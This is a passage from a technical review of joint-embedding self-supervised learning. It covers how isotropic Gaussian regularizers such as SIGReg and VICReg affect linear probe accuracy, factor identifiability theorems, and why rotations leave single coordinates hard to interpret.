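which is the Fisher information, a measure of how steeply the density rises and falls. For a given covariance matrix Σ, J(p) is at least the trace of Σ⁻¹, and only a Gaussian reaches that minimum. For a fixed total variance, the trace is in turn smallest when all variances are equal. The isotropic Gaussian is therefore the unique minimiser. Balestriero and LeCun also treat kernel regression, which gives nearer neighbours more weight, and derive an upper bound on its squared bias that grows with J(p) in the same way.

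Once the variances are equal, a slightly wrong bell shape does little harm by this criterion, but clustering does much more. In one dimension with variance 1, J is 1 for the Gaussian and 1.10 for the logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. For two Gaussian clusters centred at −0.9 and 0.9, with a total variance of 1, J is about 3.9.

### Unknown tasks and worst cases

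The theorem assumes that the total variance is fixed, the density is smooth, and new points come from the same distribution as the training points. For the nearest-neighbour probe, the slope of the target must also average zero and favour no direction everywhere in the space. The proof also assumes that the target's slope and curvature are uncorrelated, because otherwise another term of the same order in r remains. For kernel regression, the bound covers the worst case over all targets whose slope and curvature stay below fixed limits.

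The calculation also applies only to small r. Two random points from a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions are typically about 19.6 apart, so a ball small enough for the approximation would usually contain no training points. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer one shape over another, but it is a poor guide to how much that shape will improve accuracy.

The assumption about slopes doesn't hold if the label is which of the two clusters a point belongs to. The target is then flat inside each cluster and steep only in the gap between them, where there are few points. Averaging over neighbours works almost perfectly, even though J is nearly four times the Gaussian's. Image categories may well be more like this than like a target with no preferred direction.

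*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that the claim that uneven features produce more biased probes holds only for the worst case over all tasks, and that natural tasks have structure that can favour uneven features. The ridge formula also favours uneven features when the factor being probed lies on the strong direction. With variances of 1.99 and 0.01 and λ/n = 0.1, such a factor gets an R² of 0.998, compared with 0.992 when the variances are equal.

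That gain is tiny compared with the loss on the weak direction, but it can be much larger when labels are noisy and scarce. With 400 frames, an unpenalised probe on 192 Gaussian features adds about 0.93 times the label-noise variance to its prediction error, while a probe on only ten features adds about 0.03 times. If a factor lies within ten strong directions and the other 182 are weak, a ridge penalty suppresses the weak ones and gets close to the ten-feature result. If all 192 have equal variance, the penalty shrinks the ten useful directions as much as the rest.

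Das and Chaudhari also tested whether embeddings should fully match the Gaussian. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of an embedding is independent of its direction. They replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths, on the directions and on any dependence between the two, and trained vision transformers on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Over three seeds, linear probes averaged 78.9% accuracy with SIGReg, 80.0% with all three penalties, and 81.0% without the penalty on dependence. Enforcing the Gaussian target more strictly improved accuracy, but dropping the independence requirement improved it further. They develop this idea into a regularizer called PolarReg.

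The theorem still supports equal variances when labels are scarce and nobody knows which factor a probe will have to find, because they protect against the possibility that the factor lies along a low-variance direction. Auditors are often in this position, since the factor they care about may be one that training did little to emphasise. Whitening the features gives a linear probe the same protection, but only if the encoder kept the factor. The theorem doesn't address whether it did, because it compares differently shaped feature distributions that carry the same information.

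### How much the choice of regularizer changes probe accuracy

If the exact shape of the feature distribution mattered much for linear probes, SIGReg should clearly beat VICReg, which constrains only variances and covariances. Terver and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, using the same encoder and 300 epochs of training. In their projector comparison, the best runs were less than a point apart. But SIGReg averaged 89.2% over all the settings they tried, while VICReg averaged 84.9%, so SIGReg was easier to tune.

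The settings of each regularizer mattered far more than the choice between them. SIGReg scored 27.2% with a weight of 0.1, 90.9% with 10 and 80.9% with 100. VICReg fell to 10%, which is chance level, when both of its penalties had a weight of 100. These runs don't test the theorem directly, because the regularizer acted on the projector's output while the probe used the encoder's output.

Results on ImageNet are similar. Das and Chaudhari list 75.6% for both LeJEPA and VISReg, a variant that measures the mismatch with a different distance, with the same architecture and 100 epochs of training. The two are within two points of each other on most of the smaller datasets in their comparison, except for a dataset of car models, where LeJEPA scores 57.3% and VISReg 66.8%. The LeJEPA scores on these smaller datasets match those Balestriero and LeCun published, so differences in the training recipe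 could explain part of that gap.

The same comparison includes DINO, which uses a slowly averaged teacher and sets no target for the distribution of embeddings. With a smaller vision transformer and 400 epochs, DINO reaches 78.2% on ImageNet and VISReg reaches 75.7%. The training recipes differ here too, but features evidently don't need an isotropic Gaussian target for a linear probe to read them well.

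*IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) is a method for very small batches, where batch statistics are unreliable. It keeps a table with one learnable embedding for each training image, applies the regularizer to the whole table, and trains the encoder to match the entries. Almpanakis and Kreshuk tried three regularizers on medical images, with the rest of the method fixed: a penalty on positive similarity between entries, VICReg's variance and covariance terms, and SIGReg. They report that accuracy stayed within about one to two points across batch sizes.

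Their evaluation, however, removes part of any advantage that even spread could have. They rescale every coordinate to unit variance before fitting the probe, which has a penalty on its weights. Variance can still be uneven along directions that mix several coordinates. The regularizers also shape the table directly but the encoder's features only indirectly.

The experiment that most cleanly separates how features are spread from what information they carry uses synthetic data. *Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) adds decoders to a joint-embedding model, so that it also has to reconstruct its inputs. Its loss includes a penalty that pulls the latent for each input towards a standard Gaussian. The inputs came from two overlapping groups, and a linear probe on the latent predicted which group each input came from. The table shows the probe's average accuracy over five runs and the distance between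 the latent's covariance matrix and the identity (the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries).

| Training loss | Distance from identity covariance | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss plus SIGReg | 0.634 | 0.996 |
| Full loss without the Gaussian penalty on this latent | 7.197 | 0.996 |
| No reconstruction | 0.229 | 0.571 |
| No reconstruction, plus SIGReg | 0.225 | 0.834 |

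A covariance eleven times further from the identity made no difference to probe accuracy, as expected from the algebra when a factor is easy to read. Without reconstruction, the covariance was close to ideal, but the probe did only slightly better than guessing. Adding SIGReg then raised accuracy by 26 points while the covariance hardly changed. More even variances cannot explain that improvement, so SIGReg must have changed what the latent contained or how it was arranged. The task has only two classes and the best scores are near the ceiling, which could hide small effects of the covariance's shape.

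### Earlier evidence from variance and covariance penalties

Older theory also links the spread of embeddings to the information they carry. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower bound on the information that the embedding of one view carries about the other view. The bound rises with the entropy of the embeddings and falls with the disagreement between views. Entropy is hard to compute, so the paper approximates it from the covariance matrix. Under the paper's assumptions, the best covariance matrix is diagonal, and large diagonal entries raise the objective. VICReg's covariance penalty and variance floor push the matrix in the same directions. The approximation is loose, though, because a covariance matrix only sets an upper limit on entropy.

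In supervised learning, labels already prevent complete collapse, so any benefit from anti-collapse penalties must come from something else. In *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet with VICReg's variance and covariance penalties added after each block of the network, then fitted linear probes on eight other datasets. Average accuracy rose from 62.3% to 68.0% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but by only one percentage point for a newer convolutional network (72.4% to 73.4%) and a vision transformer (64.2% to 65.2%).

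The ResNet-50 gains varied widely across datasets. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.5% on aircraft models, but only from 50.6% to 51.2% on a dataset of places. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to less neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's internal features to bunch together and lose diversity late in training. If that is right, the penalties mainly preserve details that did not help predict the original labels, such as the differences between similar aircraft. Fitting probes to whitened features from the ordinary ResNet-50 would test this, because a gain that came only from more even variances should appear there too.

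## When do the learned features recover the true factors of the world?

A probe can find a factor only if the encoder kept it, and a joint-embedding loss does not specify which factors to keep. Klindt and colleagues proved that, in one simple kind of world, pulling views together under an anti-collapse constraint still forces the encoder to keep every factor in a form that a linear probe can read exactly. This property is called linear identifiability, meaning that the learned features equal the true factors up to a linear map. How well the result applies to real training data depends largely on how closely the data resemble the world that the proof assumes.

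### The assumed world

Suppose N numbers describe the state of the world, such as the positions and angles of a robot's parts, and write s for the list of these factors. Each factor follows a standard normal distribution, independently of the others. Between one view and the next, the factors change by

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a factor's values in the two views. The factors drift towards zero while the noise pushes them around, and the two effects balance so that every variance stays at 1. With ρ = 0.9, a factor at 2 moves to 1.8 on average, give or take 0.44.

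The encoder f receives only an observation x = g(s), such as a camera image, where g is unknown and can be highly non-linear. Write h(s) = f(g(s)) for the embedding as a function of the factors, and let it have N coordinates, as many as there are factors. Training minimises

E‖h(s′) − h(s)‖²

on condition that h(s) follows an isotropic Gaussian. The theorem therefore describes a network for which SIGReg has fully succeeded. As in LeJEPA's image version, there is no predictor.

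Training cannot distinguish the true factors s from a rotated or reflected copy of them. An isotropic Gaussian is the same in every direction, so if Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, the embedding Qs has the same distribution and loss as s. The first theorem shows that this is the only ambiguity. The loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and an encoder h reaches that minimum exactly when h(s) = Qs for some such Q. A linear probe can undo Q, but Q still makes single coordinates hard to interpret.

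### Why non-linear features lose

If every coordinate of the embedding has mean 0 and variance 1, the loss expands to 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(s′)hᵢ(s)]. Minimising the distance between views is then the same as maximising the correlation between each coordinate's values in the two views. The features that minimise the loss are therefore the functions of the factors that are most predictable from one view to the other.

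Hermite polynomials answer it. They do for functions of Gaussian variables what sine waves do for periodic signals: any function with finite variance is a weighted sum of them. The first three are s, s² − 1 and s³ − 3s, and they are uncorrelated with one another. From one view to the next, the expected value of the degree-k polynomial shrinks by a factor of ρᵏ. For degree 2 this takes one line to check:

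E[s′² − 1 | s] = ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1)

Different polynomials do not correlate across views either. A coordinate with a share w₁ of its variance in degree 1, w₂ in degree 2 and so on therefore has a correlation across views of

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1, and ρ² is smaller than ρ, so the sum is at most ρ and reaches ρ only when w₁ = 1. Any non-linear part therefore lowers the correlation, so every coordinate of the best embedding must be a linear function of the factors. Identity covariance then makes the matrix of coefficients orthogonal. The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture except that the network can represent the solution. Klindt and colleagues also checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning, taking some standard results as given.

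The argument uses only the variances and covariances of the embedding, so whitening is enough. VICReg should do equally well in this world, because pulling the views together shrinks each coordinate's standard deviation to the floor set by the variance penalty, while the covariance penalty decorrelates the coordinates.

### A feature that is one-fifth quadratic

Real networks only come close to the minimum, and the third theorem bounds the damage. Let δ be the excess of the distance between views over the least possible for an embedding with the same total variance. Let ε be the distance of the embedding's covariance matrix from the identity, and let D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Then for some rotation or reflection Q,

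E‖h(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

Take a single factor, ρ = 0.9, and the feature

h(s) = √0.8 · s + √0.2 · (s² − 1)/√2

The feature has variance 1, of which 80% is linear and 20% quadratic. Its correlation across views is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, compared with 0.9 for a linear feature. The loss is 2 − 2 × 0.882 = 0.236 and the minimum is 0.2, so δ = 0.036 and D = 0.036/0.18 = 0.2. With ε = 0, the bound is 0.24. The actual error is about 0.21, with 0.2 from the quadratic part and (1 − √0.8)² ≈ 0.01 from the shrunken linear part.

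The bound is close to the actual error here because the non-linear part has the lowest possible degree. If that fifth were cubic, the bound would rise to 0.52 while the actual error stayed the same.

A gap of 0.036 is small for such a distorted feature, and it shrinks as the views become more alike. At ρ = 0.99, the same feature has a correlation of 0.988, and the gap is only 0.004. Neighbouring video frames are often at least this similar, so training on them only weakly favours removing the distortion. Calculating the gap also requires ρ, which researchers know in simulations but not for real video.

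### Why the factors must be Gaussian and equally fast

The second theorem is a converse. It still assumes that the factors are independent, that their distribution is constant over time and that the noise is additive, but it allows any distribution. If the best whitened embedding is always linear in the factors, then the factors must be Gaussian.

The proof rests on the fact that the best embedding consists of the slowest-changing functions of the factors. For a factor with density p that diffuses with constant strength K, these functions φ satisfy

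(1/p) · d/ds [K p φ′] = −λφ

where λ measures how fast φ changes. Putting φ = s gives K(log p)′ = −λs, so log p is a downward parabola and p is a Gaussian. For other distributions, the slowest function still rises or falls steadily with the factor. The embedding then preserves the factor's order, but along a curve.

The conflict is even more direct with SIGReg. An invertible linear map of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so an embedding that matches SIGReg's Gaussian target exactly cannot represent non-Gaussian factors linearly. A linear probe can still predict some of these factors accurately. For example, suppose a block is equally likely to be anywhere along a track. If the embedding encodes the block's position transformed to be Gaussian, the encoded value has a correlation of 0.977 with the true position, so a linear probe could reach an R² of 0.95.

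Klindt and colleagues trained with SIGReg, VICReg and InfoNCE (a contrastive loss) while varying the factors' distribution from heavy-tailed through Gaussian to nearly uniform. For all three methods, linear recovery was best when the factors were Gaussian. With heavy tails, recovery dropped quickly under VICReg, while SIGReg and InfoNCE tolerated a wider range of shapes, so constraining more than the covariance helped there.

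Another demanding condition of the forward theorem is that all factors share the same ρ. Suppose the lighting in a scene changes slowly (ρ = 0.99) and a gripper moves faster (ρ = 0.95). The square of the lighting factor has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98 across views, which is higher than the gripper's. An encoder with two coordinates therefore gets a lower loss by storing the lighting and its square and dropping the gripper. This may be one way world models lose objects. Whitening permits this encoding because a Gaussian factor and its square are uncorrelated. An exact Gaussian target would forbid it because one coordinate is a function of the other, but the theorem does not cover what would happen instead. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of displacement in a simulation with unequal speeds. By their analysis, avoiding it requires that the fastest factor change at most twice as fast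 as the slowest.

They defend the Gaussian assumption with the central limit theorem, arguing that the quantities that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences. They concede that this is an argument rather than evidence. Robot scenes have many exceptions, since walls bound positions, joint angles wrap around, and a cube moves with the gripper that holds it.

### What a planner gains

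The fourth theorem concerns planning. A rotation Q preserves distances, so ‖Qs − Qs*‖ = ‖s − s*‖ for any goal s*. A planner that scores plans by squared latent distance, as LeWorldModel's does, would therefore rank them the same way it would with the true factors, provided its predictions are right. The same holds for any cost function that a rotation leaves unchanged.

Planning with distances between features requires more than probing does, because stretching some factors and squeezing others would distort those distances but leave a probe's predictions unchanged. Even the true factors help the planner only where straight-line distance is a good measure of progress, which it is not when a wall blocks the way.

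The theorem applies only to the encoder, and the predictor must still learn what actions do. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) covers the encoder and predictor together, again with recovery up to a rotation, when states are Gaussian and actions are sufficiently varied. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the model's training error to bound how far a plan falls short of the best one, without requiring the model to recover any factors.

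### Simulations that meet the assumptions

In one two-dimensional test, Klindt and colleagues scrambled the factors by rotating each point around the origin through an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. This winds the plane into a spiral but leaves the distribution exactly Gaussian. An encoder that copied its input would therefore satisfy SIGReg perfectly and leave the factors scrambled. The term that pulls the views together unwinds the spiral, and an encoder trained with both terms recovered the factors with an R² of about 0.99.

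Recovery depends on the balance between the regularizer and the pull between views. In a sweep over regularizer weights (λ) and correlations (ρ), R² exceeded 0.97 for λ between 0.001 and 0.005 and ρ of 0.9 or 0.95. At λ = 0.5 it fell to about zero, because the regularizer overwhelmed the pull between views and the encoder produced a Gaussian cloud from which almost nothing about the factors could be decoded linearly. For λ between 0.05 and 0.1, a range that includes LeJEPA's default, recovery dropped when ρ rose to 0.99. The best weight in a toy problem is a poor guide to the best weight for images, but these results show that matching the target more closely does not guarantee better recovery.

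Next, they increased the number of factors from 2 to 4,096. A randomly initialised invertible network mixed the factors, and a linear probe on the raw mixtures reached an R² of 0.72 to 0.78. With up to 2,048 factors, SIGReg and VICReg both recovered them with an R² above 0.999, and their results were nearly identical, as expected from the proof. With 4,096 factors and a batch size of 256, R² dropped to 0.66 for SIGReg and 0.65 for VICReg. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 raised SIGReg's R² to 0.9994, while quadrupling the number of random directions had no effect.

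Klindt and colleagues attribute the failure to the batch being smaller than the number of dimensions, which makes the batch covariance matrix singular. That can't be the whole explanation, because a batch of 256 is also smaller than the number of dimensions at 512, 1,024 and 2,048, where recovery was nearly perfect.

InfoNCE was erratic, with an R² of 0.9999 at 16 factors, 0.57 at 128 and 0.73 at 2,048. Its similarity measure had a fixed width, and when the embeddings had many dimensions, all similarities between them rounded to zero, which removed the gradient. A better-chosen width would probably fix this.

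The encoder in this experiment had an architecture designed to invert the mixing. The results confirm that gradient descent can find the optimum when the encoder can represent it, but an image encoder may not be able to represent it.

World models also add a predictor, which the theorem does not cover. With eight factors, R² was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small non-linear network. In principle, a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted embedding, allowing the distortion to persist without increasing the loss. This did not happen in these runs, but no proof rules it out.

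### Too few dimensions, or too many

Nobody knows the number of factors in real data. When the world had eight factors and the embedding fewer dimensions, the average R² over the factors was close to the ratio of the two numbers:

| Embedding dimensions | R² for reading the eight factors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.99 |

In these runs, the encoder recovered about as many factors as it had dimensions and represented the rest poorly, which gave an average of 0.49. When all factors are equally fast, the theory also permits every factor to be half readable, because any four-dimensional slice of the factor space gives the same loss. We don't yet know what determines which factors the encoder recovers. For an auditor, this outcome is worse than partial recovery of every factor, because good probe scores on several factors are no evidence about the others.

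Extra dimensions did less harm. With twice as many dimensions as factors, R² stayed at 0.99 and the extra dimensions collapsed, despite SIGReg. In the spiral problem, which has two factors, the encoder instead filled the extra dimensions with non-linear functions of those factors. The factors remained readable, but much of the embedding's variance was no longer linear in them.

In both problems, the participation ratio matched the number of embedding dimensions until there were as many dimensions as true factors. When there were more dimensions than factors, the ratio was lower than the number of dimensions. Klindt and colleagues suggest using this pattern to estimate how many factors there are. The method relies on the regularizer filling every dimension it can, and their evidence comes from two synthetic problems.

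### A robot arm, sampled in two ways

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, a shoulder and a wrist, whose angles completely determine the picture. Klindt and colleagues trained the same type of encoder on two kinds of image pairs. The first kind used angles drawn from the theorem's Gaussian world. The second paired frames a fixed number of steps apart, taken from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets. They measured R² in both directions between the angles and the embedding, because an embedding can contain the angles along with other, non-linear content.

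| Training pairs | Correlation across views (shoulder, wrist) | R², embedding from angles | R², shoulder from embedding | R², wrist from embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95 | about 0.95 | about 0.95 |
| Policy, 1 frame apart | 1.000, 0.999 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.992, 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.915, 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

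With the policy's data, the joint angles never explained more than half of the embedding's variance. An auditor mostly needs to predict the angles from the embedding, which works better. At a spacing of eight frames, a probe recovers both angles with an R² of about 0.8. At a spacing of one frame, a linear probe cannot recover the wrist angle. Successive frames are then so similar that straightening the features brings almost no benefit, as in the worked example at ρ = 0.99.

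The policy's data violates several assumptions at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of each violation. The joints move at different speeds, and the wrist's angles are far from Gaussian. In 13.6% of frames, the shoulder has turned more than half a circle from zero, so the image no longer determines the recorded angle. Klindt and colleagues also scored all encoders on the same set of images with Gaussian angles. The encoders trained on the policy's data were therefore tested on unfamiliar poses, which probably widened the gap.

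They then drew straight lines in latent space between 30 pairs of start and goal images, and looked up the nearest real image at each step. The encoder trained on Gaussian samples produced paths about as direct as straight lines between the true joint angles, while the one trained on the policy's data produced longer paths. This tests the geometry of the latent space rather than control, because no planner chose any actions.

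Klindt and colleagues advise training on data from something like an unbiased random walk. Many world models train on recordings of agents pursuing goals, which is the condition that did worse here.

### Photographs

The true factors of photographs are unknown. ImageNet-X offers a partial substitute: human annotations of how each image differs from typical images of its class, for example in pose, background or colour. Klindt and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict these annotations from the features of several frozen vision transformers of the same size. The table shows the probes' average accuracy on the nine annotations that had more than 1,000 usable images each, where chance is 50%.

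| Encoder | Training images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | ImageNet | 67.7% |
| iBOT | ImageNet | 62.8% |
| DINO | ImageNet | 58.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 65.6% |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion | 64.5% |
| Untrained network | none | 54.5% |
| Random projection of pixels | none | 53.3% |

iBOT, like DINO, learned with a slowly averaged teacher. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are DINO's successors, and the DINOv3 encoder learned from a separate, much larger model. LeJEPA scored highest on eight of the nine annotations. DINOv3 won the remaining one, which marks objects that look unusually small.

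The comparison is uneven. Klindt and colleagues probed LeJEPA at the 64-dimensional output of its projector, but reduced the other encoders' 768-dimensional features to their top 64 principal components. LeJEPA's training had concentrated its information in its 64 output dimensions, while the other encoders lost whatever lay outside their components. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that DINO and iBOT lost proportionally more than LeJEPA's own encoder would have under the same reduction. The result shows that LeJEPA's compact output is comparatively easy to read, but not that the other encoders' full features contain less information.

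The absolute scores are also far below the near-perfect recovery in the simulations. LeJEPA reached 60.5% on pose and 59.4% on background, compared with about 53% for the untrained network. Noisy annotations limit what any probe can achieve, and non-linear probes scored only one to three points higher.

### What actions can add

An agent's video comes with a record of its actions, which the Gaussian theorem doesn't use. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the leftover rotation with an extra step after training, without using actions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) shows that sufficiently varied actions alone can separate the factors.

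In their world, the next value of each factor depends on the previous values of some of the factors, on the action, and on noise of its own. The map from factors to observations is smooth and invertible. The encoder produces an embedding zₜ inside a unit cube, and training minimises

−E[log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λH(zₜ)

where a is the action, p is the predictor's probability distribution over the next embedding, and H is entropy. The entropy term is an anti-collapse regularizer without a Gaussian target. Inside a cube, entropy is greatest when the embeddings fill it uniformly. With λ above 1, the theorem gives

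zₜ,ᵢ = rᵢ(sₜ,π(ᵢ))

so that each coordinate is an invertible function rᵢ of exactly one factor, in an arbitrary order π.

The crucial condition is that the actions affect the factors in sufficiently different ways. For d factors, the first and second derivatives of the log-probability of each factor's next value give 2d numbers per action. There must be 2d + 1 actions for which the changes in these numbers from one baseline action to each of the others are linearly independent, so ten factors require 21 actions.

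With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the second derivative is −1/σ², so this condition fails if actions move the factors without changing how noisy the movement is. For example, an arm with the same motor noise under every command would not meet it. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, recovery got worse when actions changed only the average movement or only the noise.

Recovery also implicitly requires the factors to be independent of one another at any given moment, even though they can influence each other over time in the model. At the optimum, the embeddings fill the cube uniformly, so their coordinates are independent. Since each coordinate is a function of one factor, the factors must be independent too. A cube held in a gripper also violates this requirement.

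| | Klindt and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factors at one moment | Independent and Gaussian | Independent, as the uniform optimum implies; no set shape |
| Change over time | Same speed for all, constant noise | Factors can affect each other; actions alter movement and noise |
| Actions | None | At least 2d + 1 sufficiently different ones |
| Constraint on embeddings | Identity covariance is enough | Maximum entropy in a unit cube |
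| What training recovers | All factors, up to one rotation | Each factor separately, up to order and an invertible function |

Neither guarantee implies the other. Under the Gaussian theorem, a linear probe is exact, but a single coordinate may mix every factor. The action theorem gives each factor its own coordinate, but a linear probe may be inexact because rᵢ can be nonlinear. For example, at the uniform optimum, a linear probe would have an R² of 0.95 for a Gaussian factor, by the same calculation as for the block on the track, and only 0.75 for an exponentially distributed factor.

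Entropy is hard to estimate, so the trained model, A-JEPA, uses a contrastive term instead. On simulated systems, the mean correlation coefficient between the learned coordinates and the true factors rose from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty. It fell from 0.958 to 0.531 as Liu and colleagues removed parts of the observation, breaking the invertibility assumption.

A-JEPA's coordinates matched the true factors better than those of LeWorldModel and PLDM in all four visual environments tested. In a task where a gripper moves a cube, a non-linear decoder recovered the state from PLDM's latent with an R² of 0.989, but the mean correlation coefficient was only 0.485. PLDM's latent contained the state information but mixed it across coordinates. A-JEPA's coefficient on this task was 0.865 in the run used to choose its latent size, but it was only 0.620 on the task of pushing a T-shaped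 block.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the regularizer. Liu and colleagues chose the latent size partly by how well A-JEPA recovered the known factors, then used the same size for the other models. A-JEPA's predictor also imposes an order on the coordinates by predicting each one only from itself and those before it, while the other two models have no such structure.

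## Does decorrelating features make single coordinates readable?

Decorrelating features usually doesn't make single coordinates readable. It stops coordinates from repeating each other, but many sets of uncorrelated coordinates span the same space, and most of them mix the factors. This is why the Gaussian theorem in the previous section left one rotation undetermined.

Suppose a latent represents two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, such as the standardised horizontal and vertical positions of a block. One encoder outputs (s₁, s₂). Another outputs the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

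z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

z₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

Both rotated coordinates have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the covariance matrix is still the identity. A linear probe on both coordinates still recovers both factors perfectly, since s₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and s₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. But each coordinate explains only half the variance of each factor, so the best single-coordinate R² drops from 1 to 0.5.

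More dimensions make this worse. After a random rotation of 192 factors, the best single coordinate typically explains only about 5% of a given factor, while the full probe still scores 1. Someone who inspected the latent one coordinate at a time would conclude it contained almost no information about the factors.

### Losses that stay the same under rotation

A rotation Q preserves lengths, so ‖Qz − Qz′‖² = ‖z − z′‖² and the distance between the two views' embeddings does not change. If the method uses a predictor, the prediction error also keeps its length, as long as the predictor is flexible enough to undo the rotation, predict as before and rotate the result. A predictor with linear layers at both ends can do this by absorbing the two rotations into those layers.

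VICReg's variance and covariance penalties depend only on the covariance matrix C, which a rotation Q changes to QCQᵀ. When C is the identity, QCQᵀ is too, so both penalties are zero before and after the rotation. VICReg therefore has the same loss for the readable encoder and the mixed one at its whitened optimum.

Rotating the embeddings leaves SIGReg's expected penalty unchanged throughout training, even when the embeddings are far from Gaussian. SIGReg projects embeddings onto random directions a, and aᵀ(Qz) = (Qᵀa)ᵀz, so rotating the embeddings by Q has the same effect as rotating the directions the other way. Balestriero and LeCun average over directions from the whole sphere, so rotating the directions doesn't change the expected penalty. For example, the four-point batch Square scored 0.11 along its axes and 0.006 along its diagonals. Rotating it by 45 degrees swaps those values but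 doesn't change the average over all directions.

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that, for LeJEPA, any rotation of a solution that recovers the factors is an equally valid solution. A better statistical test would not help because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, no criterion based on the distribution of isotropic Gaussian latents can detect a rotation.

The rotation that training ends at depends on the initial weights and the optimiser. Adam, a common optimiser, scales the update of each weight separately, so it may slightly favour some axes over others, but nothing makes those axes line up with the true factors. Coordinate 17 in one training run need not correspond to coordinate 17 in another.

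### Uneven variances

The symmetry of VICReg's penalties depends on equal variances. If the two factors have variances of 4 and 1, the aligned encoder's coordinates have no covariance, so it incurs no penalty. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives both coordinates a variance of 2.5 and a covariance of size 1.5, which adds a penalty of 2.25. Both versions satisfy the variance floor, so the aligned one has the lower total penalty. But shrinking the variances also reduces the distance between views, so training lowers both variances to the floor, where they are equal and the aligned encoder loses its advantage.

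When a standard deviation is below the floor, the regularizer can favor the rotated version instead of the aligned one. For example, if the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, the second coordinate of the aligned version falls 0.5 short of the floor, and the average floor penalty is 0.25. In the rotated version, both coordinates have variance 0.625 and standard deviation 0.79, so the floor penalty is 0.21, but there is also a covariance penalty of 0.14. With the weights that Bardes and colleagues use, 25 for the floor and 1 for covariance, the total penalty is 6.25 for the aligned version and 5.38 for the rotated one. An uneven covariance therefore does fix a basis, but that basis may not be the readable one.

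Uneven variances can also help identify the factors after training. If the encoder has scaled each factor differently and then rotated the result, the principal directions of the latent correspond to the factors. Whitening removes this information by giving every direction variance 1, which makes the choice of principal directions arbitrary.

### Why Barlow Twins can favour the mixture

The Barlow Twins loss compares each coordinate with its counterpart in the other view, so rotating the embeddings changes the loss even when they are white. The following calculation is not from the Barlow Twins paper, but it uses only that paper's loss and off-diagonal weight, λ = 0.005.

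Let the first factor have a correlation of 0.9 between views and the second a correlation of 0.5. With aligned coordinates, the cross-view matrix has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss is

(1 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.26

After the 45-degree rotation, both diagonal entries are (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and both off-diagonal entries have size (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. The loss is

2 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.005 × 2 × 0.2² = 0.1804

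The mixed version has the lower loss because squaring penalizes one large disagreement more than two moderate ones, and the off-diagonal weight λ is too small to offset the difference. For correlations a and b, the mixture's advantage is (1 − λ)(a − b)²/2, which is positive for any λ below 1 unless the factors are equally predictable. VICReg's distance term, by contrast, is 1.2 in both versions.

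This compares two encoders that keep both factors. If the factors are Gaussian, an encoder could get a loss of about 0.05 by dropping the second factor and storing the first and its square, as in the displacement described in the previous section.

The cross-view matrix can also be used to undo the mixing. In the rotated example, its eigenvectors are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2, which are exactly the probe weights for s₁ and s₂. After training, one can therefore separate factors that change at different speeds without labels, provided the latent is a rotated copy of them. This doesn't work when the speeds are equal, as the Gaussian theorem assumes, because the matrix is then a multiple of the identity and every direction is an eigenvector. Modest differences in speed could be the best case, since only larger ones cause displacement according to Klindt and colleagues' analysis.

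### Turning the covariance penalty off

In *Weight-Space Physics*, Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without the covariance penalty in lattice field theory, where physicists simulate quantum fields on a grid of points. In their example, two numbers called couplings define each version of the theory. They prepared 361 neural networks, each of which generates samples of the field for one pair of couplings, and trained a joint-embedding model on those networks. One encoder embeds a network's 19,689 weights, another embeds its couplings, and a predictor maps the second embedding to the first.

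The latent has 16 coordinates, but only two factors vary. Göbel and colleagues removed VICReg's covariance penalty from their main model so that the latent could shrink to the data's true dimension. They also trained a second version with the penalty at its usual weight.

| | Covariance penalty off | Covariance penalty on |
|---|---|---|
| Principal directions needed for 95% of the variance | 2.0 | 13.2 |
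| Estimated intrinsic dimension | 2.01 | 2.36 |
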